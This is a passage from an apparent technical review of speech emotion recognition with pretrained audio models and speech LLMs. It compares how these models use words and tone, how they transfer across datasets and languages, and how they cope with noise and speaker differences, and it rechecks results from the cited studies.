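| Model | Real speech | Neutral synthetic speech | Change from adding text |
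|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT large | .636 | .465 | −.042 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large "robust" | .635 | .426 | −.025 |
| HuBERT base | .532 | .378 | +.030 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | .482 | .269 | +.098 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, VoxPopuli | .448 | .217 | +.103 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | .421 | .045 | +.101 |
| XLS-R, smallest version | .359 | .031 | +.176 |
| CNN14 | .248 | −.003 | – |

The eight models rank in the same order on real and synthetic speech. wav2vec 2.0 large scores .421 on real speech while making almost no use of the words, so tone alone seems to be enough for a valence score of about .4. The models that score much higher also respond to words, and this use of words explains most of the large valence gain from pretraining.

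Adding text narrows the gap between the models. Without it, the seven transformers' valence scores range from .359 to .636, and with it they range from .522 to .610. The two best English models gain nothing, presumably because they already get much of the same information from the audio. But their scores fall slightly, and arousal and dominance scores fall for every model, so the combined network probably doesn't use its input well. A better text model can still help, as Tzeng and colleagues' competition entry showed.

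### Positive words, negative words and negation

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also synthesised sentences from templates so they could change one word at a time. The sentences came from CheckList, a toolkit for testing text models, and were mostly about air travel ("That was an excellent flight"). The table shows the fine-tuned model's average valence prediction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Negative word | Neutral word | Positive word |
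|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | .412 | .509 | .588 |
| In a sentence | .395 | .565 | .692 |
| In a sentence with a negation | .372 | .450 | .509 |

Predicted valence rises from negative to positive words, while arousal and dominance hardly change. Words such as "really" and "somewhat" make no significant difference.

When negative sentences were negated, the prediction fell slightly, from .395 to .372. It should have risen, since a flight that was not dreadful is better than a dreadful one. This drop and the larger one for positive sentences are not statistically significant, but the drop for neutral sentences is. The model seems to treat "not" as one more negative word, whatever it applies to.

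Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that the model learned this from the podcasts. In the training data, clips with more negations have slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −.14). Fine-tuning also made the number of negations much easier to read from the model's layers, cutting a probe's error by 70 percent. With real speech too, the more negations a test clip contains, the more the model tends to underestimate its valence. This correlation is only .13, so negation explains a small part of the model's errors. It could still matter for a call centre, where "no problem" and "I can't complain" are signs of a satisfied customer.

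### What the models retain of the voice

Fine-tuning for emotion does not seem to remove information about the voice. In the same study, probes predicted pitch, jitter and shimmer about as well after fine-tuning as before. The information lost was mainly about the clip's duration, which is a poor indicator of emotion.

In their 2025 replication study of older and newer recognisers, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues probed seven fine-tuned transformers using EmoDB, the acted German dataset. They averaged each layer's output over time, trained a linear model to predict standard voice measurements from it, and tested that model on new speakers. It predicted average pitch much better than variation in pitch, and also did poorly on jitter. Overall, the measurements tended to be easier to predict from the transformers that recognised emotion better. They suggest that better modelling of pitch variation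 could improve emotion recognition, because a lively voice and a flat one can have the same average pitch.

The method probably exaggerates the difference. If each frame represents its own pitch, averaging the frames gives the average pitch directly, but a linear model cannot recover the variation in pitch from that average. Average pitch is also easy to predict in a dataset with both men and women, because their pitch differs so much. But many emotion recognisers also average over time before their output layers, so they may have the same difficulty as the probe.

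A model can learn useful patterns from the voice without any words. In *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on only pitch, energy and whether someone is speaking. Its embeddings improved most over the raw measurements on labels that depend on longer stretches of speech, such as emotion. General speech models capture tone too. Pepino and colleagues showed this with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 on RAVDESS, a dataset in which the words give no clue to the emotion.

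### Scripts and inherited biases

In IEMOCAP, different pairs of actors perform the same scripts. A speaker-independent split keeps the actors apart but can leave the same lines in both the training and test data. A model that responds to words can then learn which emotion goes with which line. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) shows that this overlap inflates the scores of text-based systems, whether researchers split the clips at random or by speaker. The paper avoids the problem by testing on a script that does not appear in the training data. Wagner and colleagues warn that fine-tuned speech models can exploit the same overlap, though they did not measure how much it adds to their scores.

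Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also warn that these models may inherit the biases of text models. Sentiment classifiers, for example, can score a sentence differently when only the name or nationality of the person in it changes. The negation error shows that a speech model can pick up misleading associations with words, but they left out CheckList's fairness tests, so their results don't show whether the model has social biases of this kind.

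A model that predicts the podcast annotators' ratings should use both words and voice, because the annotators heard both. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) found that models using only automatic transcripts can match and sometimes beat acoustic models. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) cites evidence that listeners combine words and voice automatically and cannot fully ignore either, but also that the voice often influences them more. A model that relies mainly on words will therefore agree with listeners most of the time but fail on sarcasm, forced politeness and hidden distress.

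### Clips whose words and tone conflict

Since 2025, several groups have built tests in which the words suggest one emotion and the voice another. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to invent situations such as a birthday greeting to someone the speaker dislikes. They synthesised lines for these situations in Chinese and English, and 12 experts discarded clips whose tone was unclear, leaving 378 in the benchmark, TWIN-SER. For most models, they froze the network and trained a small classifier on six other datasets, but for the two Qwen speech LLMs they used the models' own answers.

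The table gives accuracy in percent. The classifiers' training data included other clips from ESD, the set of acted Chinese and English sentences, but nothing from Emo-Emilia or TWIN-SER. DAS is Peng and colleagues' own system.

| Model | ESD | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 25.6 |
| HuBERT | 80.1 | 34.4 | 32.9 |
| WavLM | 77.4 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
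| emotion2vec | 51.4 | 52.8 | 31.5 |
| Whisper | 84.5 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.0 | 69.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.6 | 70.6 | 34.7 |
| DAS | 87.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |

Peng and colleagues attribute HuBERT's fall from 80.1 percent on ESD to 32.9 percent on TWIN-SER to the conflict between words and tone. But HuBERT scores only 34.4 percent on Emo-Emilia, whose clips have no deliberate conflict, and WavLM does little better. The conflict may therefore account for only a small part of the fall. Unfamiliar recordings don't fully explain it either, because both models do better on EmoDB (53.0 and 64.2 percent), which was also new to their classifiers.

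The Qwen models seem to depend on the words, since they are less than half as accurate on TWIN-SER as on Emo-Emilia. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because Zhao and colleagues' automatic labelling of Emo-Emilia kept only clips whose words and voice seemed to match. Because the labelling relied on emotion2vec+, it may also have favoured emotion2vec.

Only DAS is more accurate than Whisper on TWIN-SER, although Peng and colleagues expected models trained on transcripts, as Whisper is, to be misled by literal meaning. DAS combines Whisper with an audio tokeniser, a network built to compress and reconstruct sound. Simply joining the two gives 53.7 percent accuracy, and DAS raises this to 59.4 percent by selecting the frames with the highest energy and weighting them. That figure may be a few points too high, because Peng and colleagues chose how many frames to keep partly by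 the results on TWIN-SER.

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested speech LLMs more directly. It used 104 sentences written by a language model, each synthesised in an angry, happy, neutral and sad voice, and told four speech LLMs to judge the tone alone and ignore the meaning. The voice matches the words in one version in four, so a model that always follows the words would be right about the voice 25 percent of the time.

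When a sentence named an emotion ("I'm so happy..."), the four speech LLMs correctly identified the emotion in the voice in 25 to 29 percent of cases, and their answers matched the words in 80 to 100 percent. A recogniser based on emotion2vec correctly identified the emotion in the voice in 46 to 53 percent of cases across all kinds of sentence. Human listeners scored between 39 and 62 percent on synthetic speech, depending on the synthesiser, and 71 percent on real recordings. The synthetic emotions were therefore hard to recognise, but this cannot explain why the speech LLMs followed the words so closely.

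Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing recordings instead of synthetic ones in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* When the words were emotionally neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the emotion in the voice from eight options 34.9 percent of the time. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored 15.7 percent, barely above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The results on clips whose words and tone conflict, mostly sarcastic lines from television, are harder to interpret. No model given only the audio beat the 39.0 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer.

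Newer speech LLMs can make better use of the voice. In Jing and Laban's tests, OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 labelled 81 percent of acted sentences correctly from the transcript alone and 91 percent when it also had the audio. But on MELD, adding the audio lowered accuracy from 61 to 54 percent with the same prompt.

Jing and Laban also measured how far words and tone diverge in ordinary clips. They used a dictionary of emotional words to place each transcript on the valence, arousal and dominance scales, and a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to place the audio. When gpt-audio-1.5 was given the audio, a one-standard-deviation increase in their mismatch score multiplied the odds of an error by 1.15 to 1.25, depending on the dataset. For a model that is wrong on 20 percent of clips, multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises the error rate to about 23 percent.

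This effect is much smaller than in the synthetic tests, perhaps because natural conflicts are milder. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 used to detect conflicts may also miss some, because it probably uses the words to predict valence. On CMU-MOSEI, the YouTube dataset, mismatch raised the error rate just as much when the model had only the transcript, so some of these clips may simply be hard to label.

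### Information that speech LLMs leave unused

A speech LLM may still encode tone even when its answers don't reflect it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. Probes on the audio encoders of four models identified the style with 82 to 85 percent accuracy. In Qwen2-Audio, probes could still identify the style with about 78 percent accuracy through all the layers of the language model, yet when asked to describe the tone, the model was right only 20 percent of the time.

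Qwen2.5-Omni was right 54 percent of the time, and its answers depended much more on the sound than on the words. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its being trained to produce speech as well as text. This is plausible, because a model cannot produce expressive speech without representing tone, but the two Qwen models differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-Omni did far better on whispering (94 percent) and laughter (85 percent) than on happy (44 percent) or sad speech (30 percent), which fits its poor result on TWIN-SER.

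Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, found a similar gap when the prompt itself contained a false statement about the voice, such as the wrong gender. On average, six speech LLMs followed the text in 78 percent of these cases. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could still identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the information that reached the language model. When the researchers blocked the model's middle layers from using the false statement as it wrote its answer, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100 to 38 percent. They found no such improvement on multiple-choice questions, the format most benchmarks use.

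The preference for text extends to plain facts. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) gave models a recording and a text that contradicted what the speaker said. GPT-4o followed the text 23.2 percent of the time despite instructions to trust the audio. When a transcript replaced the recording, the model followed the contradicting text only 0.9 percent of the time.

Training can also make a model less responsive to tone, and a small amount of suitable data can reverse this. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an audio model whose accuracy on RAVDESS fell from 35 to 21 percent after its developers added recordings of isolated words to the training data. They then briefly fine-tuned it on CREMA-D, in which actors say the same sentences in different emotions. Accuracy on RAVDESS rose to between 51 and 54 percent, while keyword recognition fell by five or six points.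 The CREMA-D data was 120 times smaller than the earlier training set, but the model could not use the words to distinguish the emotions in it.

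## How well do the models work on recordings unlike their training data?

Recognisers built on pretrained models handle unfamiliar recordings better than older networks do, but their performance depends heavily on the speech used to train them to recognise emotion. Recognisers trained on many hours of podcasts keep most of their accuracy on other English datasets, while those trained on one small acted dataset often do little better than guessing on another. Loud noise lowers accuracy considerably, and results for some speakers are much worse than average.

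Researchers use "transfer" to mean two things. In one, they keep a pretrained model and train a new classifier on the new dataset's labels, as Dutta did when comparing emotion2vec with WavLM. In the other, called a cross-corpus test, they run an already trained recogniser on the new dataset without retraining it. The cross-corpus test is closer to how a call centre would use a recogniser it buys, since few call centres have emotion labels for their own calls.

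### From podcasts to acted dialogues

Wagner and colleagues tested their podcast-trained recognisers on all 10,039 clips of IEMOCAP and on the test set of CMU-MOSI, a collection of YouTube film reviews. CMU-MOSI has ratings of sentiment (how positive the reviewer is about the film), which they used as a rough substitute for valence. The table gives CCC.

| Model | Arousal: podcasts | Arousal: IEMOCAP | Dominance: podcasts | Dominance: IEMOCAP | Valence: podcasts | Valence: IEMOCAP | Sentiment: CMU-MOSI |
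|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | .658 | .431 | .564 | .272 | .248 | .259 | .046 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, random weights | .624 | .531 | .471 | .381 | .123 | .183 | .015 |
| HuBERT large | .739 | .639 | .655 | .465 | .636 | .425 | .490 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large "robust" | .745 | .663 | .634 | .518 | .635 | .448 | .539 |

The "robust" model did best overall. Its CCC on IEMOCAP is 11 percent lower than on podcasts for arousal and about 30 percent lower for valence. Wagner and colleagues report a 21 percent drop for dominance, although their scores of .634 and .518 give a drop of 18 percent. The scores of CNN14, their convolutional baseline, fall by 34 percent for arousal and 52 percent for dominance. Its valence score does not fall, but it was already poor on podcasts.

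Valence probably transfers worst because the best models predict it largely from words. The seven pretrained models' valence scores differ widely on podcasts, but on IEMOCAP they all fall between .384 and .448. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the actors' vocabulary is too different from the podcasts' for the learned associations between words and valence to help.

Experiments with smaller models support this. With only the bottom six layers of the "robust" model, the valence score fell to .416 on podcasts but was .431 on IEMOCAP, close to the full model's .448. On the film reviews, the six-layer version scored only .218, against .539 for the full model. Reviewers state their opinions outright, so a model that has learned which words are positive can apply this to new speakers.

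### What the architecture contributes

For arousal on IEMOCAP, switching from CNN14 to a transformer with random starting weights raises the score from .431 to .531. Pretraining adds another .132.

Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. This holds for the share of accuracy lost, because the transformer without pretraining loses only 15 percent on arousal and 19 percent on dominance, not much more than the pretrained one. But it starts from lower accuracy, and pretraining contributes more than the architecture to the actual arousal and dominance scores on IEMOCAP. Without pretraining, the transformer also predicts valence worse than CNN14 does.

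Plots of the embeddings also suggest that the architecture matters. CNN14 separates podcast clips and IEMOCAP clips almost completely, with smaller clusters for gender and individual speakers. The transformers' plots have no such clusters, even without pretraining. But a two-dimensional plot can leave out much of the structure of an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, and Wagner and colleagues warn against overinterpreting it.

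Part of the architecture's advantage may come simply from how the input is scaled. wav2vec 2.0 receives each waveform rescaled to a standard volume, while CNN14 receives a spectrogram that may retain the recording's overall volume. If one dataset is louder than the other, CNN14 could predict higher arousal for the louder one, and this shift would lower its CCC. Wagner and colleagues did not test this.

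### Why an unfamiliar dataset can be easier

In their replication study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 models to recognise anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech in podcasts, then tested them on EmoDB and IEMOCAP without further training. The best was the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 that Wagner's team had released. Its unweighted average recall (UAR) was 80.6 percent on EmoDB and 61.7 percent on IEMOCAP, compared with 60.9 percent on new podcast clips. Further tuning raised the podcast score to 65.0 percent, but the EmoDB and IEMOCAP scores come from the model before that tuning.

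Recognisers normally do worse on a new dataset. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to both new datasets being acted and therefore easier. The older release of EmoDB also leaves out ambiguous clips. EmoDB is in German, so the test also involves a change of language, but the wording of its fixed sentences gives no clue to the emotion.

The winning model also had an advantage because it had already learned to predict arousal, dominance and valence from an earlier release of the same podcasts. The "robust" model without that extra training scored 49.9 percent on IEMOCAP, only slightly above the 49.1 percent scored by a small network using a summary of the hand-crafted eGeMAPS features. HuBERT large scored 54.4 percent.

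Models that did well on podcasts also tended to do well on the new datasets, with rank correlations of .909 for EmoDB and .843 for IEMOCAP. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take this to mean that researchers can choose a model by its score on familiar data. But ten of the 43 models failed to learn and scored exactly 25 percent on podcasts, the same as guessing. Most of them also scored 25 percent on the other datasets, which raises the correlations but doesn't help researchers choose between models that work.

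### The cost of not retraining

If acted speech is easier, comparing a recogniser's scores on podcasts and on IEMOCAP understates how much performance it loses on a new dataset. A better comparison tests two recognisers on the same data, when only one has learned from the new dataset. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025) make this comparison in *More Similar than Dissimilar*. They trained a small network on podcasts, using frozen WavLM embeddings and BERT embeddings of the transcripts, and tested it with and without fine-tuning on three other datasets. One was MSP-Improv, a set of acted conversations similar to IEMOCAP.

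Some of the apparent error in a cross-corpus test comes from a change of annotators. Tavernor and Mower Provost also tried adapting to a new dataset's annotators without retraining their network. The network had a separate output for each of 1,998 podcast annotators. For each annotator in a new dataset, they ran all 1,998 outputs on clips that person had rated and picked the output that best matched those ratings. They then used that output to predict the person's ratings of other clips. The table gives the CCC between the predictions and the clips' average ratings.

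| Dataset and dimension | Podcast model, unchanged | Matched annotators | Podcast model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, arousal | .629 | .631 | .695 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | .505 | .516 | .678 |
| MSP-Improv, arousal | .479 | .610 | .586 |
| MSP-Improv, valence | .466 | .538 | .597 |
| MuSE, arousal | .619 | .719 | .637 |
| MuSE, valence | .544 | .625 | .655 |

Fine-tuning improves every score, by .018 to .173. The largest gain is for valence on IEMOCAP, but it is probably inflated because the training and test data share scripts.

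Matching annotators works better than fine-tuning for arousal on MSP-Improv and MuSE, and it takes only about 15 to 20 rated clips per person. It hardly helps on IEMOCAP, where only four annotators had rated enough clips to include. The gains are more consistent for individual ratings. For arousal, the average CCC with a single annotator's ratings rises from .475 to .520 on IEMOCAP, from .320 to .415 on MSP-Improv and from .258 to .367 on MuSE.

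However, the method uses the identities of the people who rated each test clip, which a deployed system would not have. On podcasts, the network's arousal score was .658 when it used the outputs for the people who had rated each clip, but .588 when it averaged all 1,998 outputs. A single output trained on average ratings scored .599. The method is therefore most useful for predicting how a particular person, such as a therapist or supervisor who has rated a few examples, would hear a recording.

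### Training on small acted datasets

Results are much worse when the recogniser has learned from a small dataset. *SETEAB* (2026) tests several recognisers on all 12 pairings of IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE, training on one and testing on another. The best averages a weighted accuracy (WA) of only 37.5 percent, and wav2vec 2.0 base averages less. In *HyPASE* (2026), WavLM Large trained on the sitcom clips in MELD reaches an accuracy of 48.6 percent on IEMOCAP and about 34 percent on RAVDESS and SAVEE. Ma and colleagues got about 70 percent on IEMOCAP from the same model by training on IEMOCAP itself.

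*SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024) reports an even larger drop. With a frozen WavLM Large, macro-F1 averaged .765 on the dataset used for training and .161 on other datasets, though most of those tests also involved a change of language.

Zhang and colleagues ran cross-corpus tests of speech LLMs on four English datasets that differ in their recording conditions, their lists of emotions, and whether the labels record what the actor intended or what listeners heard. A low score in such a test can therefore reflect mismatched labels as well as a failure to recognise emotion in unfamiliar voices.

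Results also depend on the choice of pretrained model. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons left out models designed for paralinguistic tasks. They tested TRILLsson, a 63-million-parameter model trained to imitate a larger one. They froze TRILLsson and seven other models, trained small classifiers on one acted dataset and tested them on another, using five emotions. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two English datasets. Guessing would give about 20 percent.

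| Frozen model | RAVDESS, trained on RAVDESS | RAVDESS, trained on CREMA-D | CREMA-D, trained on CREMA-D | CREMA-D, trained on RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRILLsson | 96.4 | 72.4 | 79.7 | 62.2 |
| Whisper base | 79.7 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 38.8 |
| WavLM Base | 80.7 | 32.3 | 71.4 | 33.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 71.9 | 26.6 | 69.2 | 20.6 |

wav2vec 2.0 does no better than guessing on CREMA-D after training on RAVDESS, whereas TRILLsson is right 62 percent of the time. Phukan and colleagues credit TRILLsson's focus on pitch, rhythm and intonation, which depend little on the words. Its training data could also be responsible. TRILLsson learned from the speech in AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips, as well as from audiobooks, while WavLM Base and wav2vec 2.0 base learned from audiobooks alone.

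The comparison also puts the other models at a disadvantage, because Phukan and colleagues used only the final layer, which is a poor choice for wav2vec 2.0, and mostly tested the smaller versions. They describe their scores as averages over five folds, but nearly all the accuracies on RAVDESS are multiples of 1/192, which is what a single fold of 192 clips would give. With so few clips, chance could explain part of TRILLsson's 8-point lead over Whisper, but not its 40-point lead over WavLM.

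No test has yet compared TRILLsson with a large, fine-tuned model trained on podcasts. Similarly, *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did not compare its general-purpose audio model with speech models such as WavLM. The model came first in three of four transfer tests between acted datasets or speakers, but the other models tested were also general audio models.

### Background noise

MSP-Podcast is cleaner than many real recordings, because its developers removed clips with background music, overlapping speech or noticeable noise. To find out how noise affects recognisers, researchers add it to the test clips and describe its level by the signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels (dB) the speech and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times the power.

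Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues added street and other city sounds at 0 dB. The best model's average recall fell from 60.9 to 54.6 percent, a fairly small loss for such loud noise. Wagner and colleagues tested several kinds of noise and other alterations that, according to earlier research, do not change the emotion people hear. The table shows how much each changed the "robust" model's CCC on podcasts.

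| Alteration | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sounds other than speech, 0 dB | −.254 | −.195 | −.278 |
| Human sounds other than speech, 10 dB | −.053 | −.036 | −.080 |
| Natural sounds, 0 dB | −.145 | −.081 | −.221 |
| Natural sounds, 10 dB | −.038 | +.001 | −.051 |
| Household sounds, 0 dB | −.124 | −.081 | −.170 |
| Household sounds, 10 dB | −.026 | −.003 | −.031 |
| Part of the clip played 25 percent faster | −.080 | −.099 | −.062 |
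| Volume fading in or out | −.001 | .000 | .000 |

At 20 dB, none of the noises changed a score on podcasts by more than .02. Human sounds lowered scores the most, perhaps because they resemble the speaker's voice and some, such as laughter, express emotion themselves. At 0 dB, every noise lowered the score for valence more than the score for arousal, which makes sense if the model needs to recognize the words to judge valence.

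Averaged over all the alterations and datasets, the "robust" model's score fell by .068 and HuBERT base's by .108. CNN14's score fell by only .047, but mainly because its scores on IEMOCAP were already so low that the alterations did not reduce them further.

Babble, the sound of several other people talking, is an especially difficult background. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) tests three pretrained models in babble after fine-tuning them on clean podcasts. When the speech was 10 dB louder than the babble, macro-F1 was .555 for WavLM, .502 for wav2vec 2.0 and .422 for HuBERT. When the two were equally loud, the scores fell to .410, .311 and .191. HuBERT's .191 is barely better than the score of about .17 that a system would get by always answering "neutral", since about half of the corpus's clips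 for the four emotions tested are neutral.

The paper suggests that WavLM performs best because its pretraining mixed noise and second voices into the audio. That is plausible, but WavLM was also trained on more varied recordings. The comparison also includes no scores for clean speech, so part of WavLM's lead may be unrelated to noise.

Developers can also include noise when they train the emotion recogniser. The same paper presents a system that learns to recognise emotion and reconstruct clean speech at the same time. With unfamiliar background sounds at −5 dB, its macro-F1 was 3.6 percent higher than that of a WavLM recogniser fine-tuned on noisy speech, and 6.5 to 12.4 percent higher than those of systems that first cleaned the audio with a separate program. Training on noisy speech therefore worked better than cleaning the audio first, perhaps because cleaning also removes or distorts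 cues to emotion.

### Differences between speakers

The models mostly perform similarly for men and women. Wagner and colleagues subtracted each model's CCC for men from its CCC for women, and averaged the differences over datasets and dimensions. The average was between .007 and .029 for the seven pretrained models, slightly in favour of women, and −.043 for CNN14. They cite an older system whose arousal CCC was .234 lower for women. These averages can hide larger gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. On podcasts, for example, HuBERT base's valence CCC was .083 higher for women. Gender was the only group difference they could test, so the results don't cover age or accent.

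Scores differ more between individual speakers. Wagner and colleagues calculated separate scores for the 19 podcast speakers with at least 200 test clips. Arousal and dominance scores were similar for most speakers, but all the models did badly on two speakers, and the best model's valence score was also low for one of the two.

The CCC depends on how much a person's emotions vary as well as on the model's errors, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the model makes larger errors for that person. Suppose a model's predictions equal the annotated scores plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the speaker's annotated scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the CCC is 0.67. For a speaker whose scores vary half as much, the same errors give a CCC of 0.33.

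Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2N²ū)

Here uᵢ is the average recall for speaker i, N is the number of speakers and ū is the mean over speakers. The coefficient is 0 if recall is the same for every speaker and approaches 1 if all the correct predictions are for one speaker. Its average over the models that beat guessing was .329 on podcasts, compared with .078 and .139 on the two versions of the FAU-AIBO task. For example, the coefficient would be .33 if recall were 83 percent for half of the speakers and 17 percent for the other half.

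Some of this inequality is probably noise, since recall is unreliable for a speaker with few clips of some emotions. The average also includes weak models, and more accurate models tended to perform more evenly across podcast speakers (a correlation of −.344), so inequality is probably lower for the best ones.

### Removing the speaker from the embedding

One possible remedy is to make the embedding depend less on who is speaking. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, fine-tune wav2vec 2.0 base together with two classifiers, one for emotion and one for speaker identity. Training alternates between two steps. First, the speaker classifier learns to identify the speaker from wav2vec 2.0's output. Then it stays fixed while wav2vec 2.0 and the emotion classifier learn to minimise:

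Loss = λ × emotion loss − (1 − λ) × speaker entropy

The entropy measures how uncertain the speaker classifier is. It is highest when the classifier gives all eight training speakers the same probability, so the second step trains wav2vec 2.0 to make the speakers indistinguishable. Choi and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives both goals equal weight.

The system achieved an average recall of 60.6 percent on IEMOCAP speakers it had not heard in training, compared with 56.5 percent for wav2vec 2.0 without speaker removal. An older network scored 51.2 percent, or 59.9 percent when also trained on speed-altered copies of the clips.

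The 4-point gain from removing speaker information is doubtful. Choi and colleagues also list validation results for each of the ten folds and give their mean as 62.7 percent for SISER and 59.2 percent for plain wav2vec 2.0. But the ten SISER values average 59.6 percent, and SISER beats plain wav2vec 2.0 in only four folds. Both versions also score well below the 65.8 percent that Pepino and colleagues got from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 without normalising each speaker separately, though the two studies split the data differently.

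Choi and colleagues did not test SISER on a second dataset, so how well it works in unfamiliar recording conditions is unknown. They also did not train a new speaker classifier on the finished embeddings, which would have shown how much information about the speaker remained.

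## Do the representations carry over to other languages?

Embeddings from models pretrained on English help recognise emotion in other languages, but usually only with a new classifier trained on labelled speech in the target language. Predicting arousal requires few of these labels, while predicting valence requires more. Researchers have recently tried to replace these labels with unlabelled speech or recordings of laughter and crying.

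### An English model in nine languages

emotion2vec continued its pretraining on emotional speech in English only. Ma and colleagues then froze it and trained a small classifier on each of nine datasets, all in different languages. emotion2vec had the highest accuracy (WA) on all nine. On Mandarin television speech it scored 49.15 percent, against 47.50 for data2vec 2.0 and 44.03 for WavLM Base.

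The table gives WA in percent for four of the other languages. The last two columns come from *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers. It did not include emotion2vec.

| Dataset | WavLM Base | data2vec 2.0 | emotion2vec | WavLM Base, EmoBox | data2vec 2.0, EmoBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBESCO (Bangla) | 54.50 | 87.91 | 90.91 | 57.06 | 57.97 |
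| EmoDB (German) | 59.06 | 83.77 | 84.34 | 87.12 | 75.86 |
| AESDD (Greek) | 55.33 | 71.33 | 72.33 | 79.08 | 46.68 |
| CaFE (French) | 31.61 | 71.51 | 74.52 | 52.33 | 51.67 |

Most of emotion2vec's lead over WavLM Base was already present in data2vec 2.0, the model it started from. Averaged over the nine languages, emotion2vec is 20 points more accurate than WavLM Base but only 1.8 points more accurate than data2vec 2.0. On the German set of 535 clips, emotion2vec classifies three more clips correctly than data2vec 2.0.

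Each classifier also learned from labels in the language it was tested on. The results therefore show that the embeddings contain information about emotion in Bangla or German speech, but not that a recogniser trained on English would work in those languages. When a dataset had no split of its own, Ma and colleagues divided the clips at random, so the same speakers appear in training and testing.

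EmoBox uses different speakers for training and testing in datasets that have at least four speakers and a balanced mix of emotions. In this benchmark, data2vec 2.0 is 30 points less accurate on Bangla, and WavLM Base outperforms it on German and Greek. WavLM also did better on French and German in Dutta's speaker-independent tests.

WavLM Base does much better in EmoBox than in the original comparison, by 28 points on German, even though EmoBox separates speakers, which makes the test harder. The classifier in the original comparison probably made poor use of WavLM's embeddings. For EmoBox, Ma, Chen and colleagues normalised the embeddings first and tried several training settings for each model and dataset, which may explain the difference.

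### EmoBox's 14 languages

EmoBox covers 32 datasets in 14 languages. Twelve of the datasets are English, and most are acted. Ma, Chen and colleagues froze ten models and trained a small classifier on each one's final layer. Nine were versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec. The tenth was the encoder of Whisper large-v3, which was trained to transcribe speech in many languages.

Whisper came first on 23 of the 32 datasets. WavLM Large was the best of the self-supervised models and finished in the top three on 31 datasets, compared with 14 for HuBERT large. The gap between Whisper and WavLM Large varied a lot. On Oréau, an acted French set, Whisper scored 84.8 percent and WavLM Large 66.3. On the Greek set, WavLM Large led 84.5 to 79.2 percent, and on German the two were almost equal.

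Ma, Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper benefits from its scale and the many languages in its training data. Their benchmark cannot isolate these effects, because Whisper's encoder also has twice as many parameters as WavLM Large and was trained with transcripts. Using only the final layer may also distort the ranking. The team left out wav2vec 2.0 large because its final layer failed on most datasets.

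The classifier can matter more than the choice of model. In EmoBox, a frozen Whisper large-v3 has an average recall of 73.5 percent on IEMOCAP, compared with 43.3 percent in *Behind the Scenes*. Both studies kept training and test speakers separate.

EmoBox's cross-corpus tests are all in English. Ma, Chen and colleagues trained each classifier on one of four datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS or SAVEE) and tested it on the other three, using 240 clips from each dataset, divided equally among angry, happy, neutral and sad. Averaged over the 12 pairings, accuracy was 46.8 percent for Whisper, 38.5 percent for WavLM Large and 27.7 percent for wav2vec 2.0 base, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

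Even these scores are probably too high. To remove labelling errors, the researchers kept only the clips for which a fine-tuned version of emotion2vec predicted the labelled emotion, which also removed clips that are hard to recognise. Since transfer between English datasets is this poor, a drop in accuracy between two languages is not necessarily due to the language.

### Does multilingual pretraining help?

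Multilingual pretraining seems to make models worse at predicting valence in English speech but to have little effect on predicting arousal. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on podcasts, XLS-R nearly matched the English "robust" wav2vec 2.0 on arousal but scored much lower on valence (.359 against .635), probably because it had learned less about English words.

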